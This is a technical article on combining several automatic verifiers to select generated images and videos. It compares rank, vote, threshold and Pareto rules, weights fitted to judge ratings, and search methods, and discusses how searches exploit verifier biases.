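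Alternatively, the verifiers can vote on each pair of candidates. Two of the three prefer B to C, with or without F and G, and B also wins a majority against every other candidate. Such a candidate is called a Condorcet winner. Voting theorists still disagree about whether it should beat the Borda winner when the two differ, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *BalancedDPO* (2025) used majority votes among image metrics to train a generator, and found that this worked better than adding raw or normalised scores.

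Majority votes can form a cycle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, any rule that always turns the voters' rankings into one overall ranking must either follow a single voter, be able to override a unanimous preference, or sometimes let a third candidate affect the order of two others.

Average rank also has two practical limits. First, it needs the whole batch, because it only measures how candidates compare with each other. The best image in a terrible batch ranks as highly as the best in an excellent one, so a developer can't use average rank to decide when an image is good enough to stop. Second, ranks supply no useful gradient, because a slight change to an image usually leaves every rank where it was, and ranks jump when two candidates change places. Random search doesn't need a gradient, but a search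 that follows one would need the scores themselves.

### Counting favourites or judging by the worst rank

First-place voting uses even less information than average rank. Each verifier votes for its favourite, and the candidate with the most votes wins:

V(x) = the number of verifiers for which rₖ(x) = n.

The rule is easy to explain and works with verifiers that can pick a top candidate but can't rank the rest. In the example, though, A, C and D get one vote each and B gets none. Ties like this are likely with few verifiers and many candidates. If three verifiers ranked 64 candidates independently and at random, their top choices would all differ about 95 percent of the time.

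Even a clear plurality winner can be a poor choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates, in which one candidate wins with 8 first places although the other 13 voters all rank it last, so it would lose to each rival in a two-way contest. Plurality voting has another flaw when the voters are verifiers, because it uses only the top of each ranking, where a large search concentrates the scoring errors. Letting each verifier vote for its top k candidates (k-approval voting) reduces this problem a little. With k = 2, B would get a vote from all three verifiers.

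A more cautious rule judges each candidate by its lowest rank and keeps the candidate for which this is highest:

W(x) = the smallest of r₁(x), …, r_K(x).

B wins because its worst rank is 4, compared with 3 for C, 2 for D, and 1 for both A and E. Choosing by worst rank protects strongly against overrating, since an image that two verifiers wrongly put at the top still loses if the third puts it near the bottom.

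Judging each candidate by its lowest rank lets any one verifier wrongly rule out a good image. If the aesthetic predictor gives low scores to plain diagrams, a plain diagram that matches the prompt perfectly won't be chosen, however well the other verifiers score it. A verifier that measures something irrelevant does more damage here than in an average, where the other scores can outweigh it. The rule also ignores the other ranks, so it can't distinguish a candidate with ranks 30, 31 and 30 from one with 30, 64 and 64.

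### Setting minimum scores

Another approach uses some verifiers only to exclude unacceptable images. The developer sets a minimum tₖ for each of these verifiers, discards every candidate with sₖ(x) < tₖ for any of them, and ranks the rest with one chosen verifier. Because a high score on one verifier can't make up for falling below the minimum on another, this approach suits tasks with a strict requirement, such as a poster that must show the right product no matter how attractive it is.

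However, the choice of minimums can decide the result. In the example, requiring a CLIPScore of at least 0.70 removes A and E, and ranking the remaining candidates with ImageReward then picks D. Adding an aesthetic minimum of 6.0 also removes D, so B wins. A CLIPScore minimum of 0.78 leaves only C, and a minimum of 0.85 leaves no candidates.

The highest achievable reward also varies between prompts, as Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* when they generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts. A fixed minimum may therefore reject every image for a hard prompt and none for an easy one. A relative minimum, such as the top half of the batch, adapts to the prompt, but whether an image passes then depends once more on the other candidates, and the images that pass may all be bad. The verifier that makes the final ranking needs particular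 care, because the search can still exploit its errors among the candidates that pass.

Ban and colleagues tested a milder version of this rule in training. Their generator was learning to add unrequested, garbled text and to turn requested illustrations into photographs, so they built detectors for both faults. When a detector found a fault, the training rule lowered an above-average preference reward to the average and left a below-average one unchanged. Images with no detected faults received no bonus.

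They compared this veto with simply adding the detector's result to the reward. With the veto, an AI judge preferred the trained generator to the original in 63.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.6 percent with the added term. When PickScore supplied the preference reward, the figures were 57.1 and 41.9 percent. Their explanation is that an added term gives the generator a new target to exploit. The results come from training with a single random seed, and best-of-n doesn't train a generator that could learn to exploit the detector. Still, a veto seems more natural than averaging for a verifier that can only detect whether a fault is present.

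The same study also found that a check should apply only to prompts it suits. One reward penalised content the user hadn't requested, which makes sense for a strict specification but not for "a country road in an Impressionist style", where a few extra flowers would be fine. Applying this reward only to strict prompts raised the win rate from 60.5 to 64.2 percent.

### Keeping every candidate that no other beats

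All the rules so far make some trade-off between verifiers. The Pareto set postpones it. One candidate *dominates* another if it scores at least as well under every verifier and better under at least one:

sₖ(y) ≥ sₖ(x) for every k, and sₖ(y) > sₖ(x) for at least one k.

The Pareto set contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. To find it, Ba and colleagues compare all pairs and record in a square table which candidate dominates which. In the example, B beats E under all three verifiers, so E drops out and A, B, C and D remain.

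*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the weighted sum the naive way to select with several rewards. It instead trains a generator towards the Pareto set and away from the corresponding set of worst candidates. A weighted sum can miss good compromises, which is one reason to prefer the Pareto set. If two verifiers score three candidates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), no positive weights will select the third, but the Pareto set includes it.

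The Pareto set is a weak defence against verifier hacking, though, because it always keeps a candidate that any one verifier scores above all the others. A stays in the set because it exploits the aesthetic predictor. Ba and colleagues didn't rely on the Pareto set alone. They also used GPT-4o to look for early signs of collapse during training and removed the reward model responsible.

The set can also be large. If three verifiers rank 64 candidates independently, about 12 remain on average, and adding verifiers increases that number. A person can choose from a set that size, but an automatic search needs another rule to pick one.

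Keeping only the candidates in the Pareto set before applying that rule can help. C dominates both F and G, so this leaves four candidates, and ranking them makes B the choice again. This doesn't solve the problem in general, because a new candidate that scores best under one verifier stays in the set and can still change the ranks of the others.

### Near-copies act as extra weight

When several verifiers rank candidates the same way, equal weights give that shared ranking more influence. Suppose the developer adds verifiers that all rank the five candidates exactly as the aesthetic predictor does. Each one adds 5 to A's rank sum and 4 to B's. After five additions, A and B are tied at 32. After six, seven of the nine verifiers give the same ranking, and A wins by 37 to 36.

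How quickly this happens depends on the rule. In the table, the minimum-score rule requires a CLIPScore of 0.70 and an aesthetic score of 6.0 and then uses ImageReward, and the copies give the same scores as the original predictor:

| Rule | Choice among A–E | Choice among A–G | Aesthetic copies needed for A to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | A | A | None, A already wins |
| Mean of standardised scores | B | B | 2 |
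| Average rank | B | C | 6 |
| First-place voting | A, C and D tie | A, C and D tie | 1 |
| Worst rank | B | C | No number is enough |
| Minimum scores, then ImageReward | B | B | No number is enough |
| Pareto set | A, B, C and D remain | A, B, C and D remain | The set does not change |

Standardised scores switch the choice to A after only two copies because they preserve A's large aesthetic margin, which ranks reduce to a difference of one place. Exact copies don't affect the worst rank, since repeating a rank can't change which one is lowest.

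Real verifiers are rarely exact copies, but when two are similar, such as PickScore and HPSv2, the preferences they share may still count twice. A developer can avoid this by averaging the ranks within each group of similar verifiers, then averaging across the groups. In the example, the seven aesthetic verifiers would together count as one, and B would win again.

### How much protection average rank gives

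Averaging ranks limits the effect of one verifier overrating an image, because the most that verifier can do is rank the image first. With three or more verifiers, an image that one ranks first and all the others rank last can never be chosen. For example, if three verifiers rank 64 candidates from 1 (worst) to 64 (best), that image's average rank is 22. The average across all candidates is 32.5, so at least one other candidate must have an average rank of 32.5 or higher.

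Most images that exploit one verifier won't rank last under the others, but they still need a high average to be chosen. An image that ranks first under one verifier and in the middle under the other two averages 43. If the verifiers' rankings of the other candidates are unrelated, the best of those candidates will typically average about 56.

The protection largely disappears when the same flaw fools two of the three verifiers. If both rank the image first, which counts as 64, and the third ranks it in the middle, its average is 53.5. It needs a rank of only 40 from the third verifier to reach 56. If the flaw fools all three, the image gets the highest possible average, and its ranks are identical to those of an image that all three rightly put first.

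## Setting the weights: what video studies did

Average rank gives every verifier the same weight. That can work badly for video, because several common metrics reward stillness and together can outweigh the one that rewards movement. Some video researchers have therefore given their verifiers unequal weights.

### Why a frozen video scores well

Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*, combined six automatic metrics from VBench, a standard benchmark for video generators. The last column shows roughly what each would give a video that repeats a single frame:

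| Metric | What it measures | Score of a frozen video |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | How closely each frame resembles the first frame and the previous one, according to DINO | The maximum |
| Motion smoothness | How well a network can rebuild every second frame from its neighbours | Close to the maximum |
| Dynamic degree | How much movement there is between frames | The minimum |
| Aesthetic quality | The LAION predictor's average rating of the frames | The rating of that one frame |
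| Imaging quality | Freedom from blur, noise and overexposure in each frame | The score of that one frame |
| Text–video consistency | How well the video matches the prompt, according to the video–text model ViCLIP | Depends on the prompt |

Subject consistency shows the problem most clearly. For a video of T frames, it is the average, over frames t = 2 to T, of

½ (⟨d₁, dₜ⟩ + ⟨dₜ₋₁, dₜ⟩),

where dₜ is the list of numbers that DINO produces for frame t, and the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. If nothing changes, every similarity is 1 and so is the score. Movement can only lower it, even when the prompt asks for movement.

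The two frame-by-frame metrics can add to this bias, because fast movement often blurs individual frames. Only dynamic degree directly rewards movement, and Oshima and colleagues found that it tends to correlate negatively with many of the other metrics. An equally weighted ensemble of all six would therefore probably favour videos with little movement, even though the metrics use different networks.

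Suppose the prompt is "a dog races across a beach" and three of the metrics score three candidates (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Dynamic degree | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barely moves | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| The dog runs | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| The dog changes shape as it runs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

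Average rank picks the dog that barely moves.

### Weighted ranks in Video-T1

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Video-T1*, multiply each verifier's rank by a weight before averaging:

R(x) = (c₁r₁(x) + … + c_K r_K(x)) / K,

where cₖ is the weight of verifier k. Equal weights give ordinary average rank, and only the ratios between the weights affect the choice.

In the example, no weight on dynamic degree makes the good video, the running dog, win outright. If dynamic degree has weight w and the other two metrics have weight 1, the weighted sums are 6 + w, 4 + 2w and 2 + 3w. The nearly still video wins when w is below 2, the shape-changing dog wins when w is above 2, and all three tie when w is exactly 2. This case is extreme because dynamic degree ranks the candidates in the reverse order of the other two metrics. Still, when metrics conflict this strongly, reweighting their ranks can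 replace one fault with the opposite one.

The verifiers in Video-T1 probably conflict less, because each judges several aspects of a video. VisionReward predicts human preferences from weighted answers to 29 questions. VideoScore is a multimodal model trained on human scores for several aspects of quality. VideoLLaMA3 is a general model for understanding images and video.

Liu and colleagues tested six open generators with 0.6 to 5 billion parameters. Three were diffusion models (OpenSora 1.2 and two sizes of CogVideoX), and three were autoregressive (NOVA and two versions of Pyramid-Flow). They ran random search with 1 to 30 noise samples, choosing videos with either a single verifier or a mixture of verifiers, and evaluated the chosen videos by VBench's total score, which combines 16 aspects of quality. They also chose videos by their VBench scores, which showed the highest score that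 any verifier could reach.

With every verifier, results improved as the number of samples grew, then levelled off. The mixture's curve was higher than those of the single verifiers. However, the paper presents this comparison only as plotted curves and doesn't state the weights or how the team chose them. The result supports combining verifiers, but a reader can't tell whether unequal weights did better than plain average rank would have.

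The result also depends on VBench, which was the only evaluation. VBench had no part in the mixture's choices, which strengthens the experiment, but it contains some of the metrics that reward stillness. The team collected no human ratings to check whether people would also prefer the mixture's choices.

Search raised the total score of the larger Pyramid-Flow setup, built on FLUX, from 81.61 to 86.51, and its score on prompts with multiple objects from 61.08 to 88.93. NOVA's total rose only from 78.56 to 79.80. These figures use the better result of random search and a tree search, so they slightly overstate the method's benefit. Motion smoothness and flicker improved less, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to the generators' limits and partly to the difficulty of assessing flicker. For the prompt "A person is clapping", more search still didn't produce believable hands, and no weighting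 can help when none of the candidates is good.

### Fitting weights to a judge's ratings

Oshima and colleagues weight the scores themselves and describe how they found the weights. Their combined reward is

r*(x) = (w₁r₁(x) + … + w₆r₆(x)) / (w₁ + … + w₆),

where rᵢ(x) is the video's score on metric i and wᵢ is that metric's weight. They fitted the weights in four steps:

1. Generate 64 videos for each prompt with Latte, a text-to-video model with 1.1 billion parameters.
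2. Ask Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate each video from 1 to 10, considering visual quality, whether the amount of movement suits the prompt, smoothness and prompt match.
3. Compute the six metrics for every video.
4. Try every combination of the weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and keep the one whose reward correlates best with Gemini's ratings.

Six metrics with five possible weights each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Trying them all takes little compute, because the metrics need computing only once.

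Weighted scores can select the compromise that weighted ranks missed. In the example, the running dog wins for any w between 0.4 and 3, because scores take into account how far it leads the shape-changing dog in consistency. However, the result also depends on the metrics' scales, so the team made them roughly comparable by taking the logarithm of the total movement and dividing it by 16.

They repeated the fitting for four sets of prompts. One contained 30 captions from the MSRVTT video dataset, and the other three came from DEVIL, a benchmark that sorts prompts by how much movement they call for. Single metrics often correlated poorly with Gemini's ratings, while the weighted reward correlated best in every set. The paper shows the fitted weights and the correlations for individual metrics only in charts.

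The weighted reward's lead is less impressive because the best combination could not have done worse than the best single metric on the videos used for fitting. The 15,625 combinations include those that give all the weight to one metric. Testing whether the weights generalize requires new videos, preferably for new prompts.

The weights varied sensibly with the prompts. Dynamic degree received more weight for prompts such as "A boat hits a big wave and flips, landing upside down" than for calm ones such as "cat looks at the camera". Subject consistency and motion smoothness mattered more for predicting Gemini's ratings on the calmer sets. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) left the amount of movement out of its annotators' scoring because it mostly depends on the prompt.

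A single set of weights therefore won't suit every prompt, as a further test of Latte illustrates. Oshima and colleagues ran their search on the MSRVTT prompts with weights fitted to three different prompt sets. VideoScore, which had no part in the fitting, then rated the results on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Prompts used to fit the weights | Temporal consistency | Dynamic degree | Average of five aspects |
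|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 2.01 | 2.91 | 2.40 |
| MSRVTT | 2.27 | 2.88 | 2.53 |
| DEVIL, medium movement | 2.26 | 2.89 | 2.54 |
| DEVIL, high movement | 2.03 | 2.90 | 2.42 |

The weights from the medium-movement prompts worked as well as those fitted to MSRVTT itself. With the weights from the high-movement prompts, the gain in the average shrank from 0.13 to 0.02. The team takes the test as evidence that fitted weights carry over to other prompts, but this seems true only when the prompts call for a similar amount of movement, which apparently matters more than the exact weights.

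Reusing weights also saves time. Fitting them takes 64 Gemini ratings per prompt, or 960 seconds at 15 seconds each. The team's beam search scores 32 unfinished videos at each of 50 steps, so using Gemini for every score would take 1,600 ratings per prompt, or 24,000 seconds. (The paper gives 102,400 seconds, which doesn't match its figure of 15 seconds per rating.) But in an ordinary best-of-64 search, Gemini could rate the 64 finished videos directly, which takes as long as fitting weights for that prompt. Fitting saves time there only if the weights are reused for other prompts.

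The paper compares best-of-64 selection by single metrics and by the weighted reward on example prompts from the four sets. Choosing by subject consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetic quality or imaging quality tended to select videos with little movement. Choosing by dynamic degree often selected videos whose contents changed inconsistently from frame to frame. Text–video consistency worked relatively well on its own but could miss faults in individual frames. The weighted reward gave more balanced results. These examples illustrate how each metric fails, but the paper shows only sample frames, without ratings. The comparison also leaves out an equally weighted reward, so it can't show that fitting the weights was necessary.

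### Do the weights inherit the judge's biases?

These weights depend on the choice of judge, so they may reproduce Gemini's rating tendencies. Fitting them to GPT-4o's ratings instead gave movement more weight.

Neither judge agrees closely with people. On TVGE, a set of generated videos with human ratings, Gemini's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the human ones, and GPT-4o's had 0.51. A correlation of 0.5 means one set of ratings accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Oshima and colleagues conclude that optimising for these judges improves perceived quality rather than merely gaming the metrics. That seems too strong, because moderate agreement on ordinary videos doesn't show how a judge will rate the unusual ones that a search selects.

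Some of Gemini's mistakes were large. It gave 8 out of 10 to a picnic video that was supposed to show six sandwiches and two bottles of juice, while people gave it 1.5 out of 5. It also gave 8 to a portrait of a girl with missing arms, which people rated 1.2. Newer judges have made large errors too. He and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet the video frames and the human annotators' written comments, but not their scores. About 16 percent of the model's 14,853 scores still differed from the human scores by two or more points on a five-point scale.

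The weights can't copy every such mistake, though. None of the six metrics counts sandwiches, so no choice of weights can reproduce Gemini's leniency about them. Because there are only six weights to adjust, errors unrelated to the metrics will largely average out over many videos. But a consistent preference for one of the measured qualities, such as movement or attractive frames, will affect the weights and, through them, the search.

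The human evaluation is the best answer to the objection. Three people compared videos found by searching on the Gemini-fitted reward with videos generated without search, and overall they preferred the searched ones. VideoScore, a model trained on human ratings, also scored the searched videos higher. Neither result would be likely if the weights mainly reflected quirks of Gemini's that people don't share.

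But these results support searching with this reward more than they support its particular weights, because people might also have preferred searching with equal weights to no search. The three raters also preferred the team's beam search to best-of-64, even though beam search used fewer generator evaluations (2,500 against 3,200). Both methods used the same fitted reward, so this comparison tested the search method. Nobody compared Gemini-fitted weights with equal weights or with weights fitted to human ratings, so the objection is only partly answered.

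### The case for simpler metrics

Another response to biased judges is to avoid learned preference models such as VideoScore. Cong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Can Test-Time Scaling Improve World Foundation Model?*, which deals with models that generate video to simulate physical surroundings, for uses such as training self-driving cars. They prefer what they call rule-based metrics, which they consider more objective, easier to extend and less prone to hacking.

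One team compared VideoScore's ratings of visual quality and temporal consistency with simpler metrics for the same two qualities, such as an aesthetic score and a measure of whether objects persist from frame to frame. They generated driving videos with Cosmos-4B and used each set of metrics to pick the best of N. The simpler metrics gave more stable improvements and agreed better with the team's inspection of the videos, although the paper shows this comparison only in a plot.

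"Rule-based" is a misleading name for these metrics because the aesthetic score comes from the LAION predictor and the temporal measures rely on CLIP and DINO, all of which are trained networks. Cong and colleagues claim that such metrics contain no external biases, but the LAION predictor is biased towards stylised images. They also cite the language model DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that rule-based rewards resist hacking. The comparison is weak because a rule can check a maths answer exactly but can't check whether a video looks good.

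A better argument for simple metrics is that each measures one recognisable thing, so a bad one is easier to find and remove. The team tried different metrics as the reward and judged the chosen videos by FVD, a video counterpart of FID. They kept temporal consistency and perceptual quality, which helped most. Three-dimensional consistency helped little, probably because distant points in road scenes made the measurements noisy. Leaving it out is the same as setting its weight to zero, which would not be possible with a single overall score from VideoScore.

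With the two remaining metrics, the results mostly improved as N grew from 1 to 16. On the nuScenes driving dataset, FVD fell from 637 to 599 (lower is better). On Waymo, another driving dataset, it fell from 120.3 to 116.1 at N = 8, then rose to 120.0 at N = 16. That rise could be noise or an early sign of verifier hacking. VideoScore's rating for movement rose slightly, from 3.86 to 3.89, so there is no sign that the search was choosing stiller videos. Each video continued nine frames of driving footage, which probably made a frozen result unlikely. A two-metric reward that works here might fail when there is no footage to continue.

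### Testing verifiers on the mistakes they will face

Whether a developer fits weights or just drops bad verifiers, the result depends on which examples they use to test the verifiers. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) measured how much the wrong examples can worsen the result. Its verifiers judged written statements about existing videos, not the quality of generated ones, so the numbers don't transfer directly to video generation.

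Each of the 400 videos has a true statement paired with two kinds of false statement. In one video, some jars are partly hidden when a phone first appears. One false statement is that the phone never appears, and the other is that the jars are fully visible when it first appears. A verifier can reject the first just by detecting the phone, but it has to check the jars to reject the second.

Weng and Huang chose among eight setups, made up of four vision-language models that each either answered directly or reasoned in writing first. They repeatedly split the videos into 320 for choosing a setup and 80 for testing it. Choosing by accuracy on the denials always selected InternVL3.5-38B answering directly, which was right on 54.1 percent of the wrong-detail pairs in the test videos. Choosing by accuracy on wrong details always selected a version of Qwen3-VL-32B, which was right on 63.0 percent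 of those pairs, 8.9 points more (95 percent interval 2.5 to 15.3).

The choice also mattered when the verifiers picked the best of five answers from another model. The first answer was correct 44.0 percent of the time. InternVL raised this to about 48 percent and Qwen to about 53 percent, so the verifier chosen on the wrong test gave only about half the gain. Testing with wrong details was also more realistic. Of 100 wrong answers that people checked by hand, 73 had a wrong detail and only 3 denied the event.

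InternVL had done well on the denial pairs partly because it could get most of them right without the video. Under direct judgment, its accuracy was 86.5 percent with the video and 74.6 percent without it. Shuffling the frames changed accuracy under direct judgment by at most 5.6 points for each of the four models, which suggests they relied little on the order of events. Developers can run the same checks on their own verifiers. If shuffling the frames hardly changes the score, the verifier probably isn't measuring motion.

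The loss from choosing on the wrong examples wasn't always clear. Among the four setups that reasoned in writing, it was 4.5 points, with an interval that included zero, and the study covered only a few mid-sized open models. Still, the main lesson probably carries over to fitting weights. If the labelled set mostly compares good videos with badly broken ones, fitting will give more weight to verifiers that recognise broken videos. Those verifiers may not help in a search over 64 candidates, where the choice is usually between several decent videos.

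### How to fit weights on a small labelled set

None of these studies tests a complete recipe for fitting weights to human judgments. The following procedure combines what worked in them with safeguards against the problems above:

1. *Collect prompts like the ones users will write.* Sort them by how much movement they call for, and set aside about a third of each group for testing. Splitting by prompt matters, because videos for the same prompt are too similar to provide an independent test.
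2. *Generate candidates with the generator you will actually use.* For each prompt, include each verifier's favourite as well as some candidates picked at random. The favourites are the videos most likely to exploit a verifier, and they include the near-misses that a search has to tell apart.
3. *Ask people which of two videos for the same prompt is better.* Give several people the same small batch first to see whether they agree. He and colleagues trained their annotators in rounds of 30 to 50 videos with feedback. In trials of 30 videos, all the annotators' scores were within one point of each other for 80 to 97 percent of the videos, depending on the aspect. If people can't agree, there is no clear preference for the weights to fit.
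4. *Put the scores on comparable scales and try a few simple weights.* Weights of 0, 1 and 2 are enough to begin with, because a finer grid makes it easier to fit accidents of a small sample. Keep the combination that most often gives the preferred video the higher score.
5. *Test it on the prompts you set aside.* Compare the fitted weights with equal weights and with the best single verifier. With 200 independent pairs, a measured accuracy of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a lead of two or three points may mean nothing. Unless the fitted weights are clearly better, use equal weights.
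6. *Run the full search on those prompts.* Use as many candidates as you plan to use in practice, and have people compare the videos chosen with fitted and equal weights without knowing which is which. This catches exploits that are too rare to appear in a small labelled set.

Step 4 counts correct choices within each prompt instead of using one correlation across all the videos, because a search only compares videos for the same prompt. A correlation across prompts can be high partly because the metric gives higher scores to videos for easy prompts. Such a metric could receive a large weight and still be useless for choosing between two candidates.

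Calm and fast-moving prompts should have separate weights if each group has enough labelled pairs. Otherwise, only the weight on movement should differ between them. The test should be repeated whenever the generator changes, because a new generator may make different mistakes.

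## Choosing the search method and the number of candidates

An ensemble that chooses well among random candidates may still fail under a stronger search. Random search only chooses among images generated from randomly drawn noise. Stronger methods use the scores to decide which noise to try next, so they can reach images that random draws would almost never produce, including ones that exploit several verifiers at once.

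### Random search or small steps

Zero-order search repeatedly moves to the best of a few nearby noises, so it could reach such a rare exploit gradually if each step towards it raises the combined score. With 96 candidates and two neighbours per round, it makes about 48 choices, each building on the last. But it starts from one random noise and searches only near it, so it may never come near the exploits or the best images.

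In Ma and colleagues' tests, this narrow range seems to have mattered more. They ran their average-rank ensemble on the DrawBench prompts with FLUX.1-dev, spending 2,880 NFEs on each search. An LLM grader, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then rated five aspects of each chosen image from 0 to 100:

| Search method | LLM grader | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 84.29 | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
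| Random search | 88.18 | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| Zero-order search | 87.25 | 5.99 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| Search over paths | 86.84 | 6.02 | 0.76 | 1.34 |

As on ImageNet, they attribute this result to random search's faster convergence. The two local methods use their budget to improve mediocre starting points, so they are slower both to produce gains and to exploit the verifiers' biases.

Slowing the search down seems to reduce the improvement more when the verifiers are good. Zero-order search achieved 92 percent of random search's improvement on the LLM grader with the aesthetic predictor alone, but 76 percent with the ensemble. This is weak evidence, because the gaps are at most about a point on a 100-point scale and come from one image per prompt.

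Random search is still the better default for an ensemble with a budget of around 100 candidates. Rescoring the batch with another verifier is also less useful after a local search, because the first verifiers have already influenced which images were generated.

### Scoring candidates before they are finished

Beam search and search over paths drop weak candidates partway through denoising, based on predictions of the finished images. Early predictions are blurry and show only a rough layout.

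In *TTSnap*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2025) generated 80 images for each of 200 prompts with FLUX.1-dev, using 20 denoising steps, and compared ImageReward's ranking of the predictions with its ranking of the finished images. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. A fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

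| Denoising steps completed | τ, ordinary ImageReward | Pairs in the same order | τ, after fine-tuning on unfinished images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 50% | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 55% | 0.251 |
| 5 | 0.271 | 64% | 0.464 |
| 7 | 0.448 | 72% | 0.592 |
| 10 | 0.622 | 81% | 0.689 |
| 15 | 0.811 | 91% | 0.810 |

Dropping candidates after one step is practically the same as dropping them at random. Even halfway through generation, ImageReward scores put about one pair of candidates in five in the opposite order from the final scores.

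An ensemble offers little protection here, because all its members receive the same blurred prediction. If a small object hasn't appeared yet, none of them can score it. Yu and colleagues tested this kind of early pruning with the summed ranks of ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. They measured how much each verifier's score for the final image improved across a range of compute budgets. Compared with ordinary best-of-n, pruning with the unmodified verifiers made this improvement 2.4 percent larger on ImageReward, 0.7 percent on PickScore and 5.1 percent on HPSv2. Pruning with each verifier alone gave similarly small gains of 3.3, 2.4 and 1.8 percent. Combining the verifiers therefore didn't solve the problem, though Yu and colleagues didn't check whether the three made the same early mistakes.

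Fine-tuning the verifiers worked much better. Yu and colleagues trained each one to predict, from an unfinished image, the score it would give the finished one. Training started with nearly clean images, moved on to noisier ones, and took two hours per verifier on four A100 GPUs. With the fine-tuned verifiers, the gains over best-of-n rose to 10.9, 20.4 and 21.8 percent.

After this training, the verifiers can prune candidates earlier. The best settings for the ordinary verifiers were to check after steps 7 and 13, keeping 60 and then 70 percent of the candidates. The best settings for the fine-tuned verifiers were to check after steps 5, 7 and 12, keeping 40, then 50, then 60 percent. By the paper's figures, a budget that covers about 20 candidates without pruning covers about 29 with the ordinary verifiers and 50 with the fine-tuned ones.

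However, each fine-tuned verifier learns to imitate its own final scores, including its biases, so better pruning helps the search find exploits more efficiently as well as good images. The measured gains could come from either, because the same three verifiers both selected and evaluated the images. Yu and colleagues say that combining verifiers helps prevent overfitting to any one of them, and the winning ImageReward score was indeed lower with all three than with ImageReward alone (1.35 against 1.50, both for best-of-n). Only an independent judge could tell whether the images were better, though.

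Baraldi, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifier Matters* that current video verifiers are also unreliable at early denoising steps. Fine-tuning them on partly denoised videos improved the results of greedy search, beam search and successive halving, which repeatedly discards the weaker candidates.

### Gradient ascent on the noise

Gradient search puts the most optimization pressure on an ensemble because it calculates how to change every number in the starting noise to raise the combined score fastest. Much the same calculation produces adversarial images, which fool a network through changes that mean nothing to a person.

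The method of Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, applies this calculation to a sum of several verifiers. Earlier methods had to follow the gradient back through many denoising steps and took 10 to 40 minutes per image. ReNO uses generators that make an image in one step, which reduces the time to between 20 and 50 seconds. Leaving out a momentum term, each update is

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + η∇[λK(εₜ) + w₁R₁(xₜ) + … + w₄R₄(xₜ)],

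where εₜ is the noise after t updates, xₜ is the image the generator makes from it, η is the step size, and R₁ to R₄ are the verifiers. The term K keeps the noise realistic, and λ is its weight.

| Verifier | Usual range of scores | Weight | Weight if every range were 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | −2 to 2 | 1 | 4 |
| HPSv2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 5 | 1 |
| CLIPScore | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PickScore | 20 to 30 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

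On comparable scales, ImageReward has about 62 percent of the total weight. The other three all use the same size of CLIP model.

The generator learned from Gaussian noise and may produce strange images from anything else. K therefore rewards noise of a typical length:

K(ε) = (d − 1) log ‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2,

where d is how many numbers the noise contains and ‖ε‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of their squares. K is highest when the length is √(d − 1), or about 128 for 16,384 numbers. This is a loose constraint. If every number were exactly 1, the length would be almost perfect, but the result would look nothing like random noise. Eyring and colleagues added other limits, stopping after 50 updates and capping the size of each gradient. They also deliberately avoid searching for the highest possible score, because an image that reached it might be an exploit.

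Did combining the verifiers prevent artefacts? They tested every combination on the one-step generator SD-Turbo, using T2I-CompBench for prompt match and the aesthetic predictor, which had no part in the search, for appearance. These are some of the results:

| Verifiers used in the search | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
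| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore | 0.778 | 0.630 | 0.746 | 5.713 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

CLIPScore and ImageReward improved prompt match but lowered the aesthetic score, while combining all four verifiers improved both. Most of the gain in prompt match came from ImageReward, and adding CLIPScore to the other three made almost no difference.

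A leave-one-out test gives more direct evidence against exploitation. Eyring and colleagues optimised three of the verifiers and checked whether the omitted one's score also rose. For SD-Turbo, ImageReward's score rose on 90 percent of images when it was left out, and CLIPScore's on 80 percent. Such consistent gains would be unlikely if the search had mainly exploited quirks of the three verifiers it used, unless the omitted verifier shared those quirks. The ImageReward result is more convincing because ImageReward doesn't use CLIP.

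People also preferred the optimised images to SD-Turbo's ordinary output 77 percent of the time. But the raters never compared images optimised with one verifier to images optimised with four, so the preference could be due to the limits on the noise or to ImageReward alone. The clearest sign of hacking came from a brief trial with the aesthetic predictor as the objective, in which the score rose but the images didn't always look better. This supports leaving that predictor out, though it doesn't show that the other four are safe together.

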